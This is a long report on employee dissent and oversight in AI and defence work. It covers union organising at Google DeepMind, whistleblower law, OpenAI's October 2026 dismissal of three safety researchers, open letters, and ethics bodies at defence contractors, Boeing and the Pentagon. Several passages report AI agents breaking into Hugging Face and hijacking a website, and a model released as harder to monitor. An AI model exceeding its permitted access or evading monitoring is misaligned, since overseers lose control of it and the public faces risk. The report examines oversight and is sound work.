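The unions could still use their new position to press for more, since they would have a regular meeting with management and some protection when organising, and staff could strike. British law generally protects unions from lawsuits over properly balloted strikes about pay, conditions or duties. A right to refuse certain tasks may therefore be the easiest demand to pursue, because it concerns employees' duties. A strike mainly about which governments Google sells to might not be protected.

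The researchers have more bargaining power than most employees. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind hasn't laid anyone off in years and worries about people leaving. Sofia Liguori, who was part of the union effort before she resigned, argued that models such as Gemini need constant work and that Google couldn't risk a strike. But organisers fear that AI will eventually make researchers easier to replace, which is one reason they want a union now.

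Liguori resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries, after using sick leave and holiday to stop work when the Pentagon deal became known. She also published a clause in DeepMind's employment contract that banned staff for life from criticising the company. Google then said it would ease the terms for new employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), and Steinhorn reported that it was also considering changes to existing contracts. Google made no similar concession on its military contracts, which would have been much more expensive to change.

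Union organising has also become easier in Britain. Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) reports that a new right of access to workplaces led Google to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, including King's Cross in London. In the United States, Google has never recognised the Alphabet Workers Union, formed in 2021, for bargaining, Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* (2026) reports. A union in London would also have no authority to bargain for the Google staff in America who sell to the Pentagon.

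### Employees who favour defence work

Some employees want to work with the military, including those who were disappointed when Google left the drone-swarm contest. In a survey of 160 AI professionals in the United States, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in 2020, 38% felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded projects and fewer than a quarter felt negative. They were more willing to help with humanitarian projects than battlefield ones. The survey is small and predates both the current models and the dispute with Anthropic, but it suggests that petitions give a misleading picture of opinion in the industry. It would also be misleading to count everyone who didn't sign as a supporter of military work, since many people who keep quiet are busy, unsure or worried about their jobs.

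Employees who support defence work can also make a moral case. If a democracy's armed forces are going to use AI, these employees may want the best engineers to build it, and they may think an elected government should decide how to defend the country. A successful protest also takes away work they consider valuable.

The protesters disagree among themselves too. Kalinowski supported some national security work, and Turner's proposal would have allowed missile defence, logistics and much intelligence analysis. The DeepMind organisers want to end all use by two militaries, so a company that adopted Turner's proposal could still face a strike in London.

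Microsoft tried to accommodate both groups in 2018, when some employees objected to its bid for a large Pentagon cloud contract. Smith said the company would continue to supply the US military, but that people who didn't want to work on such projects could ask to move to another team. An individual right of refusal similarly lets employees follow their conscience with little effect on colleagues who disagree, but the contract usually goes ahead with other people doing the work. Refusals affect what the company can sell only when the people refusing are as hard to replace as Google's nine cloud engineers.

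## Safety warnings by staff, retaliation and whistleblower law

Employees who protest a military contract can often cite facts already reported in the press. Safety staff usually have a harder time, because their concern may rest on a test result or a gap in monitoring that the company treats as secret, and they can't prove the danger without revealing it. How widely a warning spreads therefore depends a great deal on whom the law and the employee's contract allow them to tell.

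### From a manager to the press

Employees normally raise a safety concern with a manager first. California protects employees who tell a supervisor about a suspected breach of the law, but many dangerous practices in AI development are legal, and the manager may do nothing. Two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, months before those models broke into Hugging Face. Executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. These details come from a New York Times report that members of Congress cited in a letter to OpenAI, as described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI later ran its new monitors on a replay of the incident, and they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead, which suggests that the two employees had identified a gap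 the company could have closed.

An employee can also bypass executives and take a concern to the board, which may have the power to halt a release. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, sent its board a memo about weak protection against espionage. By his account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, HR gave him a formal warning for doing so. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He said the stated reason was that he had shared a document with outside researchers, and OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Colleagues who heard his account would have thought carefully before writing to the board, whether or not it was accurate.

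Outside evaluators such as METR may understand a technical warning better than anyone in government, but employees who talk to them have the least legal protection. Employees can tell an evaluator only what the company permits. US trade secret law gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose secrets to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime, but it doesn't mention evaluators.

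Employees get much more protection when they go to a regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop staff from contacting it, and pays some informants 10% to 30% of the fines it collects. But the SEC's job is to protect investors, so it could act if a company lied to shareholders about a dangerous model, but might not have the power to act on the danger alone.

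Employees who take their warnings to the press can reach the largest audience but have very little protection. An employee who gives a reporter confidential information can be fired and sued, and may also lose unvested shares. If a company grants a researcher $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years and dismisses them after one, they forfeit $3 million. Even the shares they keep may be hard to sell while the company is private, because the company often decides who can take part in a sale.

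### OpenAI's exit agreements and "A Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

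After Vox reported the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that the company was removing the terms and had set up a hotline for staff.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The full text, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, asked companies to:

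- stop using agreements that ban criticism of the company over risks
- provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Companies had the most reason to resist the last request, because the employee would largely decide whether the other routes had failed. Executives could reasonably fear that anyone who lost an argument would feel entitled to leak. The signatories partly answered this objection by accepting that staff should not release secrets unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous channel existed, they should use it first.

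In July 2024 a separate group of whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's severance and non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, wrote to Altman about the agreements on 1 August 2024. Two Democrats, Warren and Trahan, also asked him how OpenAI protected whistleblowers.

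OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* compared seven developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so after a scandal, so it's hard to give it much credit for openness. The comparison is also better evidence of what companies publish than of how they treat people who complain. Fifteen months later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

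### The dismissals of October 2026

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company asked METR to investigate. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, six days of access, and that critics thought this was too little. METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later the researchers published a reply, and each described the reason OpenAI had given them.

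| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the rules as they stood |
| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes |
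| Balesni | Worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and executives knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |

In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that Korbak said he was told the reason for his firing only verbally, before a security guard took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, with several violations, but gave no details.

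On 9 October OpenAI said its decision to dismiss the researchers followed "a thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Bloomberg reported that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. A researcher might use that setting to hide a leak or simply as a security precaution. The three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company or being the source of an article in The Information about a technique that made OpenAI's models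 harder to monitor.

The most useful disagreement to resolve is whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was still developing its policies during the work. Dated copies of those policies would help outsiders decide between the two accounts, at least in Korbak's case. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not discussing former employees in detail, but its silence means their colleagues have to guess which conversations could get them fired.

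Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, to avoid changes that would make its models harder to monitor, and to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations, but they did not ask for their jobs back.

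Critics saw the timing as hypocritical. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, recalls that Altman had called "employee-like access" for evaluators "a great idea" on 12 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The dismissals came two days later. The writers help AI whistleblowers, so they were unlikely to side with the company. OpenAI could also invite evaluators in and still control what each employee tells them without contradicting itself. But an evaluator who hears only what executives have approved will find it harder to learn about problems those executives have missed.

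On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November, but as members of the minority party they couldn't compel a reply. Neither a reply nor a lawsuit by the researchers appears to have become public by early December.

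### Would whistleblower law have protected them?

Nolan's article quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, who thought existing law probably would not have protected the researchers. He wrote on X that California protects people who report inside their company or to the government, but that he knew of no law covering disclosures to a private safety organisation. He added that he didn't yet know enough to say whether the dismissals were justified.

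California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025, nine months after his letter to OpenAI, but the bill does not appear to have become law.

| | SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
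| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered? | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Employees, former employees and contractors |
| What can they report? | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act | Specific and substantial dangers to the public, security lapses and breaches of federal law |
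| Whom can they tell? | Managers, colleagues with authority to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority | The company or a public authority, and in some circumstances the public | The company, a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, or Congress |
| What can they win? | A court order and legal fees | Remedies under national law, such as compensation | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

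All three researchers probably did the kind of work that SB 53 covers. The law may not cover their conversations with METR, however, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI's staff. The law refers to colleagues with authority to investigate, and METR's staff were not Korbak's colleagues, although a lawyer might argue that METR was acting as OpenAI's own investigator.

The researchers might have a better case if they had also raised dangers internally. Balesni, for instance, says he discussed the loss of monitorability with directors and executives. He would first have to show that he had reasonable cause to believe OpenAI's activities posed a specific and substantial danger, and that his warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate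 reasons. But a general worry that future models will be harder to monitor might not be specific enough to meet the first requirement, and Wang's report about the email doesn't look like a safety disclosure.

Grassley's bill would add protection for employees who talk to Congress and let them complain to the Department of Labor, much as nuclear workers can, but it would still not protect those who talk only to METR.

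The European directive goes further than either American text because it sometimes protects people who speak publicly. To qualify, they must usually have reported first and received no adequate response in time, unless the danger to the public is imminent or they have good reason to expect retaliation. This protection resembles the last request in *A Right to Warn*. But a private conversation with METR isn't a public disclosure, and someone working in California for an American company would probably struggle to use European employment protections.

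Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. Anyone can call their organisation a safety group, and a company could hardly keep a secret if its staff could disclose it to any such group they trusted. A legislature could limit the protection to evaluators that a regulator has approved and that have agreed to keep information confidential. The 2024 letter asked for a channel to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. SB 53 instead requires large developers to let covered staff report anonymously inside the company, send monthly updates on the investigation to those who report, and brief directors every quarter.

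Julie Menin, the speaker of New York City's council, proposed paying whistleblowers part of the fines recovered from AI companies whose violations they report, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The payment could offset some of the value of the shares that an employee loses by speaking out. It would not help employees who report dangerous but legal conduct, because there would be no fine.

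### "Pacing the Frontier"

Some of the most widely heard warnings contained no secrets. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories worried about AI systems doing more and more of the work of building their successors. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them worked at OpenAI, and Wang coined the term "pacing".

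Signing the letter was less risky than going alone to the press. The letter expressed an opinion about policy, and a company that dismissed hundreds of its researchers for signing would have badly damaged itself. The signatories also asked for rules that would apply to every company, so they weren't asking their employers to fall behind competitors.

Company leaders adopted much of this position within weeks. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

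The title is good evidence that the letter influenced how Amodei described the problem, but weaker evidence that it changed his mind. The Hugging Face break-in and later incidents gave executives their own reasons for concern, and shared rules suited them better commercially than slowing down alone. The letter probably made it easier for executives to speak, because they knew that many of their staff would support them.

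The signatories had less success with the government they addressed. The White House accord relied on voluntary commitments, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, resigned in early September 2026. In posts viewed millions of times, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards systems that can improve themselves. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%.

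Hubinger wrote this while working at Anthropic, a few weeks before the company sold shares to the public. Anthropic isn't known to have punished him for it. Punishing him would have been awkward for a company that presents itself as worried about AI, and he had revealed an opinion rather than a test result. The freedom to make such statements is valuable, but legislators can't learn from them whether a particular model is being monitored properly.

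The political reaction was broader than after earlier warnings by OpenAI and Anthropic staff, according to *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. Democrats led the calls for new rules, but several Republicans joined them, including Anna Paulina Luna, who asked for a special House session on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Coxon also testified at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them.

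Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had resigned earlier, in February 2026, and written that "the world is in peril", as 10News reported. Sharma was more senior in safety work than Coxon and worked for the same company, but his warning didn't produce a comparable response in Congress. Coxon was more direct about human extinction, and Hubinger's agreement made it harder to dismiss him as one disgruntled employee. But the biggest difference was probably the series of security incidents that summer.

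On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published questions about those incidents, asking why OpenAI hadn't disclosed that its agents had hijacked a German website, and why it had released a model it knew would be harder to monitor. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements the same day. This was one day after Coxon's posts spread, but a company would normally need longer than that to decide its position on national legislation.

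Several bills were also under way before Coxon resigned. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had told Reuters in July that he had been working on AI legislation "for quite a while", and Representative Lori Trahan had already introduced a bill. Coxon seems to have drawn attention to these efforts and pushed more politicians to take a public position. By early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, including a revised version of Trahan's, but had passed none.

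## Ethics offices in defence ministries and contractors

Most AI companies' ethics bodies date from 2018 or later, but many American arms makers have had ethics offices since the 1980s. Staff in these offices mostly check that colleagues bid honestly, charge the right price and pay no bribes. They seldom ask whether the company should build a weapon or sell it to a particular government.

These offices may have lasted because they do not address that question. If so, an AI company's ethics body might have to choose between surviving and judging the contracts that matter most.

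### The Defense Industry Initiative

In the mid-1980s Americans learned that the Pentagon had paid $435 for a hammer and $640 for a toilet seat. Some of these prices resulted from how contractors spread overhead across orders, but some contractors also committed fraud. General Electric pleaded guilty in 1985 to defrauding the Air Force on a missile contract. That year President Reagan appointed a commission, led by Hewlett-Packard co-founder David Packard, that urged contractors to police themselves. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1986), 24 large contractors had agreed by June 1986 on a code of ethics and a way to review compliance with it. Their agreement became the Defense Industry Initiative.

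Each signatory had to write a code, train its staff, and provide a hotline or ombudsman for reporting wrongdoing. According to *In Defense of Ethics*, it also had to fill in a questionnaire about its programme, which an outside body would audit before publishing the results. The public audit was demanding for a voluntary scheme. But the questionnaire measured whether a company had carried out the principles, so a firm could probably score well while some of its staff kept cheating.

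Two years later, Pentagon officials disclosed that 37 of the 46 signatories were under investigation in at least 250 cases of contracting misconduct (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Joseph Sherick, the Defense Department's first inspector general, told the newspaper that the government couldn't rely on self-policing. An investigation doesn't establish misconduct, however, and some of the conduct may have predated the codes. Signatories also included many of the biggest contractors, which had the most contracts to investigate. A fairer test would compare signatories with similar companies that hadn't signed, before and after 1986.

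The government later made such programmes compulsory. From December 2007, procurement rules required a written code of ethics from companies with contracts worth more than $5 million and lasting at least 120 days. A year later, contractors also had to report credible evidence of fraud, bribery and some other crimes connected with their contracts, and the government could bar them from bidding if senior managers knowingly failed to do so. Most large contractors also had to run a hotline and internal controls. A contractor that closed its ethics office would therefore risk losing its main source of income.

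Serious misconduct has continued. In October 2024 Raytheon, a member of the Initiative, agreed to pay more than $950 million to settle cases that included inflated prices on Pentagon contracts and bribes to a Qatari official. The settlement shows that an established programme can miss very large frauds, although one case can't show how many frauds the programmes have prevented.

The Defense Industry Initiative is still active. ITCILO's *Defense Industry Initiative on Business Ethics And Conduct* counted 47 signatories at one point and attributed an earlier fall in numbers to mergers, not withdrawals. In the Initiative's *DII Principles*, last updated in 2013, members promise high ethical standards "in all our business dealings with the government". This is mainly a promise to treat the government honestly as a customer, and the government has a strong interest in seeing it kept.

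### BAE Systems and the Woolf Committee

In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped its investigation into dealings with Saudi officials by BAE Systems, the country's largest arms maker. BAE's board then appointed a four-person committee, led by the former lord chief justice Lord Woolf, to recommend how the company should conduct itself. BAE agreed in advance to carry out whatever the committee proposed, which Woolf called "an unprecedented step", according to 3BL Media's *‘Courageous’ BAE agrees root and branch reform*.

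The committee made 23 recommendations in May 2008. It said BAE should adopt a global code of conduct, strengthen its controls on bribery, and pay for regular outside audits. According to Transparency International's *BAE Systems* (2008), it also recommended that a senior executive run the programme, report to the chief executive, and have direct access to the chair of the board's corporate responsibility committee. Access to the chair matters because an ethics officer may need to complain about the chief executive. Moore's *Woolf's BAE ethics review calls for tougher anti-bribery controls* (2008) reported that BAE's chairman and chief executive had both admitted to the committee that the company had given too little attention to ethics in the past.

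BAE had promised its advisers far more than Axon promised its board, but it had also decided what they would examine. Woolf's committee did not investigate the old bribery allegations. According to the Campaign Against Arms Trade's *BAE ethics report ignores central questions* (2008), the committee also excluded the nature of the arms trade and the sale of weapons to governments such as Saudi Arabia's. The campaigners oppose the arms trade altogether, so no report on business conduct would have satisfied them, but the issues they raised were the ones many people outside the company cared about most.

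The old allegations led to settlements after the report. In 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in the United States to a conspiracy that included making false statements about its anti-bribery programme, and paid a $400 million fine. Years earlier it had assured the American government that it would put controls in place, but it failed to create them. This is a clear case of decoupling. In Britain it admitted keeping poor accounts of payments connected with a radar sale to Tanzania, and paid £30 million in all, most of it for the benefit of the Tanzanian people. In 2011 it paid another $79 million in a settlement over American export rules.

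Most of this conduct took place before 2008, so the settlements don't show that Woolf's reforms failed. BAE's business with Saudi Arabia continued after the reforms, and the Saudi air force flew BAE-supported jets in the war in Yemen. The new ethics staff were much better placed to catch a bribe in such a contract than to object to how Saudi Arabia would use the aircraft.

### Boeing's delegated engineers

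Boeing makes military aircraft too, but its best-documented disputes over dissent concern airliners. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of every design, so it authorises manufacturers to do some of the checking. Some Boeing employees, called unit members, examine designs, tests and finished aircraft and approve them on the FAA's behalf.

Unit members hear about problems early and can refuse approval, a power few AI ethics staff have. But Boeing pays them, and a refusal can delay a delivery their managers have promised.

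Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. A House of Representatives committee published results from an internal Boeing survey conducted in 2016, when the MAX was going through certification. Of the delegated staff who responded (Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf), 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found that some delegated staff knew important facts about the aircraft and did not tell the FAA.

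Congress responded in 2020 with a law that required an expert panel to examine the delegation system. The panel's report, which the FAA published in February 2024, drew on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and over 250 interviews. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety. Boeing had by then changed who managed the unit members, which reduced the opportunities to interfere with them. However, managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide temporary layoffs, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024). Some employees told the panel that they did not receive an expected raise after bringing up a safety concern, as ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reported. Boeing replied that it strictly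 prohibits retaliation.

This kind of retaliation is hard to prove, because a manager can nearly always find another reason for a small raise. Even a few suspected cases could make colleagues more careful about what they refuse to sign.

In a May 2024 company survey, only 47% of participating Boeing employees responded favourably to the statement that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Majority Staff Background Memo* (2024). The question and the group surveyed both differed from those in the 2016 survey, so the two results can't show whether pressure rose or fell.

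The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). In September 2025 the agency proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that had mostly come to light after a fuselage panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the ODA unit to approve a 737 MAX on schedule after the member had found that it didn't meet the standards.

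The same year, the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority until 2028. It also let the company resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for its aircraft, a power the agency had earlier taken away. The FAA has continued to delegate after two fatal crashes largely because it would otherwise need many more engineers.

### The Pentagon's AI principles

The Defense Innovation Board, a group of civilian advisers that the Pentagon set up in 2016, proposed ethical principles for military AI in 2019, and the Pentagon adopted them in February 2020. Military AI was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" meant that people should be able to switch off a system that behaved in ways they hadn't intended. The principles covered every military use of AI but didn't list any weapons that the Pentagon should refuse to build.

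In 2021 a Responsible AI Working Council began coordinating the work of turning these words into tests and procedures. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, created soon afterwards, took charge of the programme and at first reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office one level lower in the hierarchy, under the official in charge of research and engineering.

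The council had already stopped working. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that it hadn't met between late 2024 and August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) gives details of the audit:

- Officials blamed other priorities for the gap, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Staff from four parts of the military had run into problems in that period that meetings could have helped with.
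- The council still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, so it was "at risk of lapsing again".
- In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete.

The office had also filled only three of its ten authorised responsible-AI posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring. The council's collapse began before the Trump administration took office, so the change of government can't fully explain it.

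Some oversight continued at lower levels. Nine of the ten military organisations that the auditors surveyed had written oversight bodies into their guidance or begun to do so. But the guidance doesn't show that these bodies have changed any projects, and the auditors warned that the ten organisations can't be taken to represent the whole Pentagon.

In his January 2026 strategy, which also ordered any-lawful-use terms, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). To speed projects up, he ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. The responsible-AI staff, by contrast, could only advise and coordinate.

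Hegseth did not mention the 2020 principles in the strategy, according to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). The principles were written by a board that he merged into a new one later that month, calling the change a move away from "indecisive overlapping groups", according to the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026).

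One former senior official told Defense One that such policies are "window dressing" as long as testing standards stay high, since the armed services have their own reasons to keep bad software away from their troops. That is a fair point about software that crashes, but it is less reassuring when software works well and harms other people. The Pentagon had also cut about half of the office that oversees the services' testing.

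By November 2026 the AI office had become the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump told agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website now names only two leaders and that spokespeople wouldn't confirm who was running Maven. An employee or outsider with a concern about Maven may therefore not know whom to tell.

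### Britain's AI ethics panel

Britain's Ministry of Defence set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021. Its members have included an engineer from BAE and the head of Article 36, a group that campaigns to restrict weapons. The ministry's top civil servant was to chair it and choose whom to invite. Under the terms set by the Ministry of Defence (2020), the panel would have no power to make decisions and would normally meet at most once a quarter. The ministry would not publish the minutes, and members could not discuss them.

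In 2023 a member of the Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel told a House of Lords committee that the panel had so far only commented on drafts, and that its 90-minute discussions "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues, according to Drone Wars' *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023). She said members asked for more openness whenever they met. That September, while the Lords inquiry was under way, the ministry said it would start publishing the panel's minutes, according to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023). The members' requests seem not to have been enough without questions from Parliament.

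The panel's advice became part of the Ministry of Defence's policy. However, under *JSP 936 Part 1*, the ministry's detailed rules for military AI, compliance is "not determined by what an AI-enabled system does" but by how it does it. The ministry therefore declined to list unacceptable systems. It accepted that some concepts might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thought this unlikely. This approach has some merit, because the same software may be safe in a minefield and dangerous in a city. But it means that an adviser who thinks Britain shouldn't build a certain weapon has no rule to cite.

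The panel met in February 2025 and not again until December, while the ministry reorganised. At the December meeting, officials had yet to confirm the panel's future chair, and members asked to meet more often, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). In June 2026 the defence secretary and military chiefs wrote to all staff urging them to adopt AI faster than Britain's adversaries. In the letter, published by the ministry as *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), they promised to develop a legal and ethical framework but didn't mention the panel.

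### Do these offices last because they leave weapons alone?

| Body | What it judges | Who outside can insist on it | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractors' ethics offices | Fraud, bribery and pricing | The government, through procurement rules | Compulsory for most large contractors |
| Boeing's unit members | Whether aircraft meet safety rules | The FAA and Congress | Authorised until 2028 |
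| Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council | How the military applies its AI principles | Congress, if it passes a law | Resumed meeting in August 2025, without a charter |
| Britain's AI ethics panel | Principles and draft policies | Nobody, though Parliament can ask questions | Future chair unconfirmed in December 2025 |

The contractors' offices fit the hypothesis well, since they have survived for decades without ruling on weapons. But the Pentagon's council and the British panel also concentrated on how to use AI, and both were still neglected. Avoiding the hardest question may help a body survive, but it isn't enough to prevent neglect.

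Being compelled from outside explains more. The government loses money when a contractor cheats, so it requires contractors to look for cheating. The FAA needs people to inspect aircraft. The Pentagon's responsible-AI staff had no comparable backer, because the auditors could only recommend that the Pentagon fill the empty posts. The Pentagon agreed with both of their recommendations but did not have to act on them.

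Some arms makers restrict what they sell and to whom. In 2016 the German gunmaker Heckler & Koch disclosed in its annual report that it would no longer seek new contracts in "non-green countries", as DW reported. Green countries had to belong to NATO or be close equivalents, such as Japan, and meet standards on corruption and democracy. The policy ruled out Saudi Arabia, Israel, Egypt and Turkey, although Turkey is a NATO member, according to Enterprise's *No MP5 for us, huh?*. Also in 2016, the American company Textron stopped making cluster bombs, although the United States had not banned them.

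Both companies had commercial reasons for their decisions. Heckler & Koch was finding export permits hard to get and wanted a better image, according to The Independent. Textron had few orders left after the US government held up a delivery to Saudi Arabia. Jürgen Grässlin, a German campaigner against the arms trade, doubted that Heckler & Koch's promise covered its American subsidiary. These cases show that an arms maker can refuse a customer or a weapon and stay in business. But the decisions seem to have come from executives responding to governments and markets, and there is no sign that an ethics office pressed for them.

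A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to review whether each new weapon would be illegal, and the United States, which never joined, does the same as policy. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also requires senior officials to approve certain designs before development and again before use. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that Hegseth's strategy did not explicitly rescind the Pentagon's policy on human control. But the directive isn't a statute, so the Barrier Removal Board could in principle waive the approval requirement.

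## Dissent channels in energy and nuclear work

Unlike the auditors who examined the Pentagon's responsible-AI work, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can force the companies it oversees to change, because they can't run a reactor without its permission. In 1996 it used that power to make one company change how it treated employees who raised safety concerns.

### Retaliation at Millstone

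The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut had three reactors run by a subsidiary of Northeast Utilities. In 1992 George Galatis, a company engineer, noticed that staff at the oldest reactor were moving hot fuel into a storage pool sooner than the rules allowed. He spent well over a year trying to get his managers to fix the problem before he went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. TIME put his story on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three reactors had shut down.

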